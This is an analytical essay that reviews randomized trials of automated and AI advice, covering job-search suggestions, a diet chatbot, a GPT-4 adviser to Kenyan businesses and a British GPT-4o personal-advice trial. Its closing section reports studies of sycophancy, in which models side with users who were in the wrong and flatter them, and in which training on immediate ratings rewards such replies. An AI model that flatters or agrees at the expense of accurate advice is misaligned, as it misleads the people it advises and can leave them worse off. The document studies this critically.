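Who delivers advice may affect whether people follow it. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Hinz, 2025), customers of a large European savings bank received investment advice either from an AI system alone or from an AI system and a human banker who had the final say. Customers followed the joint advice more closely, and the bankers did not make the advice worse by overruling the system. A developer could therefore get better outcomes from the same recommendations by changing who presents them.

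### From more interviews to more jobs

Job search advice can be judged by whether the person later finds work. Belot, Kircher and Muller (2019), in *Providing Advice to Jobseekers at Low Cost*, avoided the problem of take-up by building advice into a search engine and compensating people for coming to use it. They invited unemployed people in Edinburgh to a university computer room once a week for twelve weeks, in two waves that started in September 2013 and January 2014. Participants searched real vacancies for at least half an hour each time. The analysis covers 295 participants.

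For three weeks everyone used an ordinary search page. About half then got a new version, which asked for a preferred occupation and suggested others. Some suggestions were jobs that people in the preferred occupation often move to, according to British and Danish records, and some were jobs that require similar skills. The next search automatically covered all the suggestions except any the user unticked. Users could return to the ordinary page at any time.

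Everyone in the advice group tried the new version at least once, and it supplied about half of the vacancies they looked at from then on. They got 44% more job interviews than the comparison group, though the standard error was 28 percentage points and the result was significant only at the 10% level. Interviews roughly doubled for people who had been searching in a narrow range of occupations, but did not increase for people who had already been searching broadly.

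Users' ratings did not reflect this. At the end of the study, 72% of participants rated the search page good or very good compared with other job sites, and the answers were very similar for the two versions.

But there was no sign that the extra interviews led to more jobs. By the end of the twelve weeks, 22% of people with the suggestions had found a job, compared with 28% of people with the ordinary page. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about 16 points worse to 4 points better with the suggestions, and another 15% of participants had dropped out without saying whether they had found work. The trial therefore doesn't show that the advice kept anyone from finding a job.

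Belot and colleagues had not expected to learn much about job finding from such a small study. They calculated that detecting a 44% rise in interviews takes about 70 observations in each group, but detecting the same rise in job finding takes 3,794, because few people find a job in any given week. This is why researchers so often measure an early step instead of the final outcome. But the early step can mislead. For example, a former bookkeeper who applies to be a hotel receptionist may get an interview and then lose out to someone with experience.

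In a second trial, the same researchers counted jobs among people who had been out of work for much longer. Belot, Kircher and Muller (2026), in *Do the Long-term Unemployed Benefit from Automated Occupational Advice*, describe the effects on stable employment and earnings as positive and large. The figures in their 2022 working paper of the same title are less decisive.

The trial began in January 2019 in Greater Manchester, on a job site run by a company that the government pays to find people work. Of the 1,394 participants, 60% were in the group that got suggestions. More than half of the participants had a disability. About one in ten had never worked, and the rest had been unemployed for five years on average. Because some people had no occupation to start from, the site also listed 18 jobs that need no qualifications. The suggestions in both trials came from employment surveys and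 lists of skills, not from a language model.

| All participants in the Manchester trial | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 525 | 869 |
| Searched on the site at least once | 57% | 58% |
| Used the suggestions in a search | none | 26% |
| Found any job by January 2021 | 32% | 32% |
| Found a job lasting six months or more | 19% | 20% |
| Reached the earnings threshold of £3,415 | 15% | 15% |
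| Average days to a stable job, for those who found one | 156 | 131 |

Low take-up was again the main obstacle. Only about a quarter of the people assigned to get the advice ever used it in a search. Nobody had to use the site, and about 600 people did all their searching elsewhere. Others searched only by keyword, which brought up no suggestions.

Belot and colleagues focused on the 800 people who searched at least once. Dropping participants after random assignment usually introduces bias, as the placebo patients in the Coronary Drug Project showed. It was reasonable here because the two versions of the site were identical until someone began choosing occupations to search for, so the suggestions could not have influenced who was included.

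Among the 800, at several points in the first year, people with suggestions were 3 to 5 percentage points more likely than the comparison group to have found a stable job. After ten months, 16% of the comparison group had one. After nine months, the share of people with suggestions who had reached the earnings threshold was about 3 points higher than the comparison group's 8%. Both results were significant only at the 10% level, and neither was significant when the researchers included everyone.

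If the whole 5-point gain came from the 44% of searchers who used the suggestions, those people gained about 11 points on average. That figure is probably too high, since others may have read the suggestions and acted on them elsewhere.

As the table shows, the differences had almost disappeared by the end of the follow-up. Among people who found stable work, those who received the suggestions found it 25 days sooner on average. The advice may therefore have helped people find jobs sooner that they would have found anyway, much as Levitt's coin seems to have sped up some changes. A month's extra pay is useful, but it is a much smaller benefit than a job for someone who would otherwise have stayed unemployed. This interpretation is uncertain because the pandemic disrupted the second year and the 25-day figure covers only people who found stable work.

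In other trials, the effects faded. Belot and colleagues cite an in-person counselling programme in Geneva that raised employment by about 5 percentage points in the first year but not in the second. It cost about 1,000 Swiss francs per person per month for the first six months. Suggestions on a website cost almost nothing per extra user, so even a small, temporary gain might justify them.

Some of that gain may have come from people taking jobs that others would otherwise have got. People with suggestions who found stable work were 19 percentage points more likely to find it in one of the 18 listed occupations (standard error about 8 points). If a warehouse has one vacancy and the advice leads Tom to apply for it, another applicant may stay unemployed. Comparing Tom with people who didn't get the advice would count his job as a gain but leave out the other applicant. The problem would grow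 if a popular AI system gave millions of people the same suggestion.

### A diet chatbot that people used without clear benefit

In the third kind of failure, people use the advice and are no better off. A small trial from May and June 2024 comes closest to showing this. In *When LLMs Can't Help*, Li, Balloccu and colleagues (2025) gave people a chatbot that commented on their food diaries, and 81 of the 87 who started completed all seven weeks. Participants received weekly vouchers, and the researchers reminded them if they stopped logging meals, so poor take-up was unlikely.

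Li and colleagues randomly assigned people to three versions of a diet chatbot. The basic version filled fixed templates with facts such as how a user's calories compared with her target. In the second, a language model reworded those messages. The full version added counselling on problems such as eating under stress. The model was Llama 3 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024. Since everyone had a chatbot, the trial tests whether a language model improved it, not whether a diet chatbot is better than nothing.

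Beforehand, the researchers had asked 20 people to compare reworded messages with the templates. They preferred the reworded message about 65% of the time and found it more natural 72% of the time. During the trial, these were the changes between the first week and the last:

| Version | Distance from calorie target | Positive mood score | Days of use per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templates only | 22.0% to 21.3% | 15.5 to 15.4 | 5.3 to 4.4 |
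| Reworded | 25.4% to 24.3% | 14.8 to 16.8 | 5.3 to 4.7 |
| Reworded, with counselling | 26.7% to 23.4% | 14.3 to 14.3 | 4.9 to 5.1 |

The counselling group moved closest to its calorie targets, and the group without counselling had the largest improvement in mood, but neither difference was statistically significant. Li and colleagues made 33 comparisons between versions, covering diet, mood and use. Two were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce one or two.

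One of the two was for carbohydrates, where the counselling group improved more than the group with only reworded messages, but not significantly more than the group with plain templates. The comparison with plain templates is the one needed to judge whether the language model helped. The other was for days of use, but the chatbot offered the counselling group a session every Friday, and that reminder could explain why they kept using it.

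With about 27 people in each group, the trial had a good chance of detecting only very large effects, of roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation, so it could have missed a moderate benefit or harm from the model. It does show that people's preference for the reworded messages did not guarantee a noticeable improvement in how they ate or felt.

Li and colleagues did not measure whether people did what the chatbot suggested, so we can't tell whether users ignored the advice or followed it without benefit. Users' comments suggest that the advice was often poor. Some found the counselling supportive, but others called it generic or counterproductive. One objected to a message that presented snacking as a way to fuel the body, which could encourage the habit she was trying to break.

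A better model would solve only some of these problems. The counselling feature had no access to the food diaries, so even a more capable model could not have told a user that her trouble began with skipped breakfasts. Users also wanted meal suggestions, which the researchers had ruled out for safety. Half of the people with the full version had trouble getting the chatbot to understand their requests, because an older program interpreted what they typed. Larger models were already available in 2024 and much stronger ones have appeared since, so we can learn little from this trial about what a current system could do with access to the diaries.

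### A business adviser that may have helped some owners and harmed others

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was far more capable than Llama 3 8B. Otis, Clarke and colleagues tested it as an adviser to small businesses in Kenya in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2023, later revised). They recruited 640 owners and gave a random group access to a GPT-4 assistant through WhatsApp. These owners could ask it anything about their business, while the others received a standard business guide. The researchers compared the two groups' revenues and profits over about five months.

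On average, the assistant had no detectable effect. But owners whose businesses had been doing relatively well at the start did about 15% better with it, while those whose businesses had been doing badly did about 8% worse. The two effects differed by 0.27 standard deviations. If the two groups were equal in size, the average gain was about 3.5%. That is too small to distinguish from zero in a trial of this size, because small businesses' takings vary so much from month to month.

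A null average effect can therefore mean that the advice did nothing, or that it did substantial good and harm in roughly equal amounts. Designers can leave ineffective advice running with little harm while they improve it, but if the advice helps one group and hurts another, the second group loses money every week they wait.

Weak businesses often recover on their own and strong ones often slip back, but that would have happened with or without the assistant, so it can't explain the result.

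If the losses are real, they are the worst version of the third failure, in which people follow advice and end up worse off for it. Otis and colleagues found that the two groups had asked similar questions and received similar advice. The researchers think the stronger owners were better at choosing which suggestions to act on and at carrying them out. For example, a busy shop that cuts its prices might attract enough new customers to make up for the lower prices, while a stall that barely covers its costs might lose money.

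This explanation is plausible, but in an early draft the researchers attributed the losses to weaker owners asking for help with harder problems, and reported larger effects, a gain of about 20% and a loss of about 10%. It is reasonable to revise estimates and explanations as the analysis improves, but the change suggests that the reason for the split is less certain than the split itself. The reason affects what to do next. If weak owners ask harder questions, the model needs to get better at answering them. If they choose badly among good suggestions, it should offer fewer, or ask more about the business before offering any.

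### Which differences between groups to believe

In nearly every trial in this section, one group seemed to do better than the rest: unsophisticated investors, people unemployed for a long time, or owners of strong businesses. These results don't support a general rule about who benefits most from advice. In Germany, the least sophisticated investors improved most when they followed the advice, whereas in Kenya, the owners who were already struggling did worse. The effects of advice may really vary that much between settings, or some of these differences may be due to chance.

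Chance could plausibly explain a difference in effect between groups, because researchers can divide people in so many ways. If advice has the same effect on everyone and a researcher tries ten unrelated splits, such as age, sex and education, there is a 40% chance that at least one will show a significant difference at the 5% level. Real differences are also hard to detect. When a trial divides its participants into two equal halves, the difference between the two effects has twice the standard error of the overall effect. So a trial just large enough to detect an average effect would need four times as many people to detect a difference of the same size between the halves.

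Researchers therefore often report that advice had a significant effect in one group and none in the other, which is much weaker evidence than it appears. In the Manchester trial, for example, suggestions had raised the share with a stable job after nine months by 7 percentage points among job seekers who had been unemployed for more than 18 months, but had no effect among the rest. Belot and colleagues had said in advance that they would look at the length of unemployment, which makes it much less likely that they found the pattern by chance after dividing the sample in many ways.

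But the suggestions may have worked equally well for both groups. Over the whole follow-up, they raised the rate at which people found stable work by an estimated 48% in the longer-unemployed group and 11% in the other. The standard errors are so large that, even if the true effects were equal, a gap of this size would arise by chance about four times in ten.

Belot and colleagues note that their Edinburgh study also found the largest gains among people who had been out of work for longer. But "longer" meant more than 80 days in Edinburgh and more than 18 months in Manchester, so the Manchester result is not a straightforward replication. Most people in Manchester's *shorter* group had been unemployed for well over 80 days, so by the Edinburgh result many of them should have benefited too. The researchers suggest that people who had only recently entered the government programme were busy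 with its other demands and paid the suggestions less attention. That may be true, but it is a new hypothesis that the trial could not test. The Edinburgh gains were also confined to people who had searched narrowly, and the Manchester data do not record how people had searched before.

A larger German trial by Altmann and colleagues, described by Belot and colleagues, provides better support. The researchers sent a brochure of general advice to more than 10,000 unemployed people and found significant benefits only among those at risk of long-term unemployment. The advice and the definition of the group were both different, so this isn't an exact replication either. The result makes it more likely that job-search advice helps people whose own methods have stopped working, but it doesn't show after how many months to offer it.

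The Kenyan result needs the same kind of check. A convincing replication would recruit new owners, define strong and weak businesses in the same way before it began, and test whether the effects on the two groups differ from each other. It would also have to use a current model, so a different result might mean either that the original split was a fluke or that the newer model gives struggling owners better advice. Researchers could distinguish these explanations only by giving some of the new owners the old model. Until someone runs such a trial, the Kenyan figures justify measuring the results for struggling businesses separately, but not refusing them the assistant.

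## The British trial of personal advice from GPT-4o

In the Kenyan trial, the assistant's advice could be judged by revenue and profit, but most personal advice has no comparable measure. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, ran a trial of advice about health, careers and relationships and measured people's well-being instead. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports that about three-quarters of those who discussed a personal problem with GPT-4o later said they had followed its advice. Two to three weeks after the conversation, their well-being was no better than that of people who had talked to GPT-4o about their hobbies.

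### Twenty minutes with a chatbot

The researchers recruited 2,309 UK adults through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They excluded seven who appeared to be using another AI system to write their messages, leaving 2,302. Each person chose a topic (health, careers or relationships) and answered 16 questions meant to identify a problem, such as whether they often felt tired or had fallen out with their parents.

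A computer then randomly assigned people to nine groups. In eight of them, people discussed their problem with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. The model's instructions varied in three ways, and each of the eight groups got a different combination. For safety, the model had either a simple instruction to keep the user safe or a long list of rules, such as giving only evidence-based advice and referring people to experts. For actionability, it had to act either like a good friend who could give any kind of advice or like a skilled counsellor who recommended specific steps. For personalisation, it was given either the user's demographic details, questionnaire scores and answers to the 16 questions, or only their answer to the question they had chosen to discuss.

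The ninth group, of about 256 people, talked about a hobby or interest. The model's instructions for this group contained nothing about advice.

Participants filled in the same well-being questionnaires before the conversation, immediately after it, and two to three weeks later. About 95% completed the follow-up, and the researchers found no sign that dropout differed between groups. Missing answers are therefore a much smaller worry here than in Levitt's experiment.

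### How many people said they followed the advice

At the follow-up, people reported whether they had followed the chatbot's advice:

| Group | Said they had followed the advice |
|---|---|
| All eight advice groups | 75.6% |
| Advice groups with personalisation | 77.7% |
| Advice groups without personalisation | 73.6% |
| People in the advice groups with the most severe problems | 62% |
| Hobby group | 59.5% |

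The safety rules and the instruction to recommend specific steps made no reliable difference. By topic, 73.0% of people followed advice about health, 70.5% about relationships and 64.8% about careers. All three are below the overall rate of 75.6%, so they must come from a somewhat different set of people.

People were most likely to follow advice about problems of moderate severity. The researchers measured severity by combining people's own ratings with GPT-4o's reading of the transcripts. They also had GPT-4o grade the main advice in each conversation by how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming it was. More than 60% of people followed the advice even when these stakes were high. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that users don't rely on AI less when more is at stake, and that developers should therefore provide strong safeguards instead of relying on users' discretion.

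The trial can't support much of a conclusion about high-stakes advice, because most people discussed fairly minor matters. The researchers left seven people with very high-stakes advice off a graph because there were too few of them to give a reliable average. Their best estimate was that people followed advice slightly less as the stakes rose, but this could easily be due to chance. Following advice on a serious matter is also reasonable if the advice is good. Someone with chest pains should be more willing to follow advice to see a doctor than someone with a stiff neck.

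Religious people, younger people, experienced chatbot users and people who found the advice surprising were more likely to say they had followed it. Overall sycophancy made no detectable difference, but in an exploratory analysis people followed advice more often when GPT-4o had flattered them in the conversation. We can't tell from this whether flattery persuades people, because someone who is keen to change may talk about her plans enthusiastically, draw compliments from the model and then do what she already intended to do.

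### Why this does not contradict the laboratory experiments

Luettgau and colleagues find it surprising that so many people followed the advice, because people in laboratory experiments discount advice and sometimes resist algorithms in particular. But participants in the trial only reported afterwards whether they had followed the advice, which does not measure how much weight they gave it.

Suppose Nadia tells the chatbot that she is always tired. It suggests an earlier bedtime, no coffee after lunch, a daily walk and a blood test. Nadia had already been meaning to walk more, and she goes for three walks over the next two weeks. She can honestly say she followed the advice, although she ignored three of the four suggestions and might have gone for the walks without the chatbot.

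By the researchers' count, GPT-4o gave advice in roughly nine out of ten of its messages to the advice groups and about four out of ten of its messages to the hobby group. Most people in the advice groups therefore had many suggestions to choose from, which made them more likely to act on at least one.

Nearly 60% of the hobby group reported following advice from a chat that wasn't meant to provide any, which suggests that people say yes to this question easily. The 16-point difference between the groups is therefore more informative than the 75.6%. But it doesn't measure how much the advice changed people's behaviour, because people may be keener to do something about a bad back than about their photography. To measure that, the researchers could have asked everyone beforehand what they planned to do, and counted how many people in a group with similar problems took the same steps without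 advice.

Some participants may also have exaggerated, perhaps because they thought the researchers wanted them to say yes. Levitt could check answers with witnesses, but the British trial had none.

### Well-being after the conversation and at the follow-up

The researchers combined 90 questions about mood, anxiety, sleep, physical symptoms, work and social life into a single well-being score. Right after the conversation, the change in the advice groups' scores was 0.09 lower than the change in the hobby group's (95% interval −0.15 to −0.03). At the follow-up, the difference was −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04).

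One unit of the score is about one standard deviation of people's scores at the start of the trial. That is the usual scale for scores of this kind, and the trial's other figures are consistent with it. The width of the follow-up interval implies that individual changes had a standard deviation of about 0.4, which is roughly what we would expect if scores had a standard deviation of 1 and correlated at about 0.9 between sessions, as these did. A difference of 0.09 is therefore small, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to about the 46th percentile.

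According to the abstract, advice temporarily reduced well-being, but the −0.09 is only the difference from the hobby group. It could also mean that talking about hobbies cheered people up while talking about problems did not. The researchers favour this explanation in their discussion, describing the hobby conversation as a temporary boost. Under either explanation, an evaluator who measured well-being only on the day of the conversation would have rated the advice lower because of a difference that disappeared within three weeks.

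The follow-up result is quite precise, and is compatible with an average benefit of at most about 0.04 standard deviations over the hobby conversation. Levitt's coin and the Moving to Opportunity vouchers each raised average happiness by about 0.1 standard deviations across everyone assigned heads or a voucher. Those studies measured happiness with a single question, so the comparison is rough, but the trial would probably have detected an average benefit of that size from the advice.

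An average can hide harm to a few people, so the researchers also counted those whose depression or anxiety had become noticeably worse by the follow-up. This happened to about 6 to 8% of each group, with no detectable difference between groups. In the hobby group, that is fewer than 20 people on each measure. The trial could easily have missed an increase from 7% to 10%, which would matter a great deal if millions of people use the same model.

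### Whether following the advice helped

In the advice groups, people who said they had followed the advice improved by 0.11 more than people who had not. The gap was larger in the hobby group, at 0.17, so the gap in the advice groups is not by itself good evidence that following good advice helped.

The timing also suggests that much of the gap has another cause. Straight after the conversation, before anyone could follow the advice, the people who would later report following it had already improved more than the others, by 0.05 in the advice groups and 0.13 in the hobby group. They may have enjoyed the conversation more, been readier to make changes, or tended to give positive answers. The placebo patients in the Coronary Drug Project showed the same kind of selection.

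Subtracting the gap that already existed after the conversation leaves 0.06 in the advice groups and 0.04 in the hobby group. Some of that could be a benefit of following advice, but it could also be the continuing effect of whatever had already made these people feel better.

If following personal advice had a large benefit, we would expect a wider gap in well-being between followers and non-followers in the advice groups than in the hobby group. The gap was, if anything, narrower. This doesn't prove that there was no benefit. Only about 100 people in the hobby group had not followed the advice, so the estimate of 0.17 for that group is imprecise, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.28. Selection may also account for different amounts of the two gaps. For example, suppose that following hobby advice does nothing, and the whole gap of 0.17 arises because cheerful people are more likely to take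 up suggestions. If that tendency accounts for only 0.05 of the gap in the advice groups, following personal advice would have raised well-being by the remaining 0.06.

The instrumental-variable method doesn't solve this problem, because the advice and hobby groups differed in their conversations and the advice they received, as well as in how many people followed that advice.

The researchers also asked people whether the advice had made them feel better. On a five-point scale, people who followed the advice answered about one point higher than those who didn't. The difference was nearly the same for advice about hobbies (0.98) as for advice about health, careers or relationships (1.00).

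### Could a general score register one solved problem?

Solving a problem may not change a person's answers to 90 questions about her life very much. For example, four of the trial's questions were specifically about sleep. If every question counted equally, someone whose answers to all four improved by a full standard deviation would gain about 0.09 on the overall score. If the chatbot produced that improvement in a quarter of the people it advised, the average would rise by about 0.02, well within the trial's interval.

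This calculation is too pessimistic in one way, because someone who starts sleeping properly will probably also have more energy and a better mood, and so give better answers to many of the other questions. But solving other problems has narrower effects. A man who gets a rash treated or settles an argument with his brother may be very glad of the advice and still feel much the same about his work, sleep and community.

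Three weeks is also too short for some kinds of advice to work. Someone who follows advice to apply for better jobs may not have had an interview by then. Following advice to have a difficult conversation with a partner could make the first few weeks worse. In Levitt's experiment, making a change on an important question showed a clear benefit at six months but not at two.

A more sensitive trial would measure the problem each person brought. In the first session, people in the advice groups rated how serious their problem was, and a second rating at the follow-up would have tested more directly whether the advice had helped. The hobby group would have needed to name and rate a problem too. These ratings could still be biased, because people who have just spent 20 minutes discussing a problem may want to believe they have made progress. Answers to factual questions, such as how many nights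 someone slept badly or whether they have spoken to their manager, would be less prone to this bias.

The trial is therefore good evidence that, within three weeks, one such conversation doesn't raise general well-being much more than a chat about hobbies does, but it is weak evidence about whether the advice solved people's problems.

### No better than what?

The title also claims that following the advice "does not improve their well-being". To test this, the researchers needed a comparison group that got no advice. But the hobby group got advice too, and most of them said they had followed it. Every group also had a conversation with GPT-4o, so if 20 friendly minutes with it had raised everyone's well-being by 0.1, whatever they discussed, the trial would have shown the same difference of about zero.

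The hobby group was a sensible choice for a narrower question. Earlier studies had found that people feel better straight after talking to a chatbot, and Luettgau and colleagues wanted to know whether discussing a problem adds anything to the pleasure of the conversation. It doesn't appear to. They also report that well-being returned to roughly its starting level in both groups, which suggests that neither conversation had a lasting effect. But we can't be sure without knowing how people would have felt if they hadn't talked to the chatbot, just as we couldn't tell from the Tongan migrants' own scores whether emigrating had helped them.

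Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* treated the trial as a sign that following AI advice is unlikely to improve someone's life. A comparison with a chat about hobbies can't support a conclusion that broad.

Another trial did include people with no chatbot. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied Flourish, an app in which an AI character talks to students about their mood and suggests activities such as keeping a journal or paying someone a compliment. They randomly assigned 486 students at three US colleges to receive the app or join a waiting list for six weeks in autumn 2024. Two of the six authors work for the app's maker, Flourish Science, and sit on its board. A third advises the company and owns shares in it. The other three, who led recruitment and data collection, declared no conflicts of interest.

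After six weeks, students with the app reported more positive feelings than those on the waiting list, by about a third of a standard deviation. They also did better over time on loneliness, belonging, resilience, mindfulness and a broad measure of flourishing. On mindfulness and flourishing, the app group stayed about the same while the waiting-list group got worse, so a before-and-after comparison of the app's users would not have shown the difference. The app had no detectable effect on negative feelings, depression, anxiety or stress.

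These results are encouraging but not very strong. The differences in trend on the six measures were all significant at the 5% level, but none would remain significant after a strict correction for the dozen outcomes that the researchers tested. Students also knew whether they had the app, and those who did may have felt looked after or wanted to please the researchers. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate such effects from those of the app's content.

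The two trials are compatible. Regular use of a friendly chatbot may make people feel somewhat better than not using one, while a single conversation about a problem does no more for them than one about a hobby. A trial could test this by comparing people who get advice about a problem, people who talk to the same model about something else, and people who have no conversation. If both kinds of conversation helped equally compared with none, the British paper's title would be wrong, but its finding that advice helped no more than talking about a hobby would still hold.

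### Other limits of the British trial

The researchers used a second AI model to check every reply from GPT-4o, and replaced any that it flagged as harmful before the user saw them. After reviewing the flagged replies, they estimated that 0.09% of all replies were potentially harmful, and that 22 of the 2,302 people would have seen at least one without this check. So few replies can hardly have changed the average result, but the estimate doesn't include any harmful replies that the second model missed.

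Harmful advice is also hard to define. The researchers trained the filter on ratings by clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors, who often disagreed. Their agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.35 across different areas, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then dropped the least consistent raters and the examples with the most disagreement. The filter's 96% accuracy at telling safe from harmful advice therefore applies to fairly clear cases.

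The trial covered one conversation with a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was more than a year old by then. A better model might give better advice, but it would still have been advising people who were paid to take part and had gone through a list of 16 questions to find something to discuss. Probably few of them faced an important choice that good or bad advice could change. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to accept a job offer, and has to reply the next morning, probably has more to gain or lose from its answer.

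People who want advice from an AI may also respond to it differently from those who don't. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather talk to a human or an AI about a recent emotional experience. They then randomly assigned each person to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation, so only some got their choice. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in another, and the analysis covered 944 people who had shared an experience. People rated the AI's support as better than a human's only if they had chosen the AI.

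The British trial gave everyone an AI, so its average may hide a benefit for people who would have chosen one. But Shi and colleagues measured how people rated the conversation, not how they felt weeks later, so their experiments don't show that such a benefit exists. A trial could check by asking people beforehand whether they would choose to talk to an AI, then comparing the later results of those who would and those who wouldn't.

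Repeated use may have effects that a single conversation cannot. In a separate study with OpenAI, Shi and colleagues had 981 people talk to an AI for five minutes a day over 28 days. Those who discussed personal matters became more inclined to take such matters to an AI and less inclined to take them to a person, while those who discussed other things did not. This change could be good for someone whose friends are unkind but bad for someone who stops calling her sister, so we can't infer from it whether people's lives improved.

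A five-day study by Google DeepMind found a similar shift. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, gave 992 people a daily conversation with an AI about a set topic in their relationships, such as how to set boundaries. In two of the three versions of the chatbot, people afterwards felt less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice than before. But everyone in the study used an AI, so the study can't show whether the conversations caused this change. With all three versions, people also rated the chatbot as more competent and useful as the days went by.

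### What personalisation changed

Of the three changes tested in the trial, only personalisation reliably affected what people did or how they felt later. It raised the share who said they had followed the advice by about 4 percentage points (interval 0.2 to 8) and well-being at the follow-up by 0.05 (interval 0.01 to 0.08). Because the researchers assigned personalisation at random, selection can't explain either difference.

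Chance might still explain the difference. If none of the three changes had a real effect, there would be a 14% chance that at least one would appear to alter how many people followed the advice. Luettgau and colleagues argue, when discussing a related result, that their Bayesian analysis needs no correction for this. A Bayesian analysis can guard against chance findings if it pulls the groups' estimates towards one another, but theirs estimated each group's average separately, so it offers little protection. The same change showed a difference on two outcomes, which is somewhat reassuring, though the outcomes are related.

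Personalisation led about 4 more people in every 100 to follow the advice. If the gain in well-being is real, these extra people probably don't account for it. To produce an average gain of 0.05 standard deviations, they would each have had to gain more than one standard deviation, which is hard to believe after one conversation. More plausibly, personalisation made the conversation itself a little better for many people, or gave better suggestions to people who would have followed the advice anyway. Even so, the estimated difference at the follow-up between people with the personalised version and the hobby group was almost exactly zero, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.06.

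The Google DeepMind study got a different result from the British trial when it tested personalisation. It gave one version of its chatbot a summary of a long questionnaire the user had filled in, another version summaries of the previous days' conversations, and a third version neither. After the first conversation, people with either personalised version were less willing to take the advice than people with the third version, by about 0.35 to 0.4 standard deviations. Willingness rose in every group over the five days. Based on the estimated trends, the gap had roughly halved by the last day for the questionnaire version, but three-quarters of it remained for the version with conversation summaries.

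Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find it intrusive when a chatbot seems to know them before they have got to know it. That can't be the whole explanation, because on the first day the version with memory had no earlier conversations to draw on, and so had no more information about the user than the ordinary version. It differed only in its instructions for tailoring replies. As the researchers acknowledge in a note, those instructions may have caused the first-day difference, perhaps by making the replies awkward.

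The studies also measured different things. Akbulut and colleagues asked participants on the day of the conversation about their willingness to take advice, whereas the British researchers asked two to three weeks later whether people had followed it. The British participants had chosen their own problem, so background information could help the model suggest something practical, while the Google DeepMind participants were discussing a topic the researchers had set. A chatbot can give much better advice to a woman who can't sleep if it has been told she works night shifts. That fact is of little use in a conversation about what she values in a friendship, and mentioning it may just irritate her.

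## Scoring AI advice by immediate ratings, delayed ratings or measured outcomes

The British researchers waited two to three weeks before asking people how they were doing. AI developers mostly train their models on judgements that people make within minutes of reading a reply. These immediate ratings are cheap and plentiful, but people can give higher ratings to advice that leaves them worse off. The alternatives take longer or depend on assumptions that are hard to test.

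### How ratings shape an AI adviser

To train a model on ratings, a developer shows people two replies to the same message and asks which they prefer. The developer uses thousands of these choices to train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which reply people would pick. The developer then trains the first model further so that its replies score higher on the preference model. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) note in *Who's in Charge?* that developers now also train on material that AI systems write from a set of principles, but that human feedback is still central.

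Suppose a user asks an AI whether to leave her job, and a rater compares two replies. One tells her to leave, and the other asks about her savings. The rater picks whichever seems better, and nobody finds out what happens to the user. The rating can therefore reflect later outcomes only as far as the rater can predict them.

Researchers often compare advisers by asking people to judge their replies. *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared four replies to each of 50 posts from a Reddit forum about self-discipline: the comment with the most votes, another highly rated comment, and new replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5. The raters were 161 people in jobs that involve giving advice, such as teaching, counselling and human resources, and they didn't know who wrote each reply. They ranked both models above the human comments overall, and by a wider margin when asked about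 long-term benefit.

But the raters only imagined that benefit. Their instructions were to suppose that the person followed the advice consistently for a few months, which real people often don't do. For instance, most of the German investors who accepted free advice followed none of it. Nobody asked the Reddit posters whether they tried any of the suggestions.

The raters may also have been judging length. In a second experiment, a language model edited the top Reddit comments, and 49 new raters compared them with edited GPT-4o replies. One kind of editing expanded the comments from an average of 113 words to 317, and this version ranked first overall. Another kind followed the first raters' suggestions and left the comments at about 120 words, and this version ranked last. The two kinds of editing differed in more than length, so this is only suggestive, but people in the *Tips From the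 Top* experiments also seem to have mistaken the amount of advice for its quality.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Ratings may do more harm when people prefer an adviser who agrees with them. The ratings would then encourage sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 language models 2,000 posts by people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

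To see how such replies affect people, Cheng and colleagues asked 800 participants to discuss a real conflict from their past with GPT-4o, such as a time they had excluded someone. They randomly assigned each person to a version with instructions to treat the person's behaviour as justified or to one with instructions to treat it as unjustified. Participants answered these questions straight afterwards, on seven-point scales:

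| Question | Difference when the AI took the person's side |
|---|---|
| How right was your behaviour? | +1.03 |
| How willing are you to repair the relationship? | −0.49 |
| How good were the AI's replies? | +0.46 |
| How likely are you to use it again for similar questions? | +0.61 |

People also trusted the agreeable version more, so a developer who chose between the two versions by users' ratings would keep the one that left people less willing to apologise or make amends.

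It is less clear that the agreeable version gave worse advice. The researchers had asked participants for ambiguous conflicts, so some may have had little to apologise for. A companion experiment with 804 people used four Reddit posts in which most readers had thought the writer was in the wrong, and the results were similar. But those participants were only imagining themselves in the writer's place. Neither experiment included a neutral AI, so part of the difference may come from the critical version making people *more* willing to apologise.

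In both experiments, the researchers measured people's willingness to repair the relationship only minutes later, and didn't find out whether anyone apologised or whether apologising helped. In the version that *Science* published under the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 2,405 people, and again find that people were less willing to make amends after a single conversation.

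In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI, and followed them for three weeks. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas. After each conversation, people with the sycophantic version felt better and more understood than people with the neutral one, found the conversation more helpful, and were more inclined to act on the advice. But over the three weeks they were less satisfied with their social lives away from the AI (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

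This is the best evidence so far that immediate ratings of AI advice can favour the version with the worse outcome, because the researchers assigned the versions at random and measured something in people's lives outside the conversation. But the difference in social satisfaction was small, about 0.2 standard deviations, and that measure was exploratory. Three of the four main outcomes showed no clear effect: how well people felt others understood them, their intellectual humility, and how favourably they rated themselves. The sycophantic version also had no detectable effect on emotional well-being or time spent with others.

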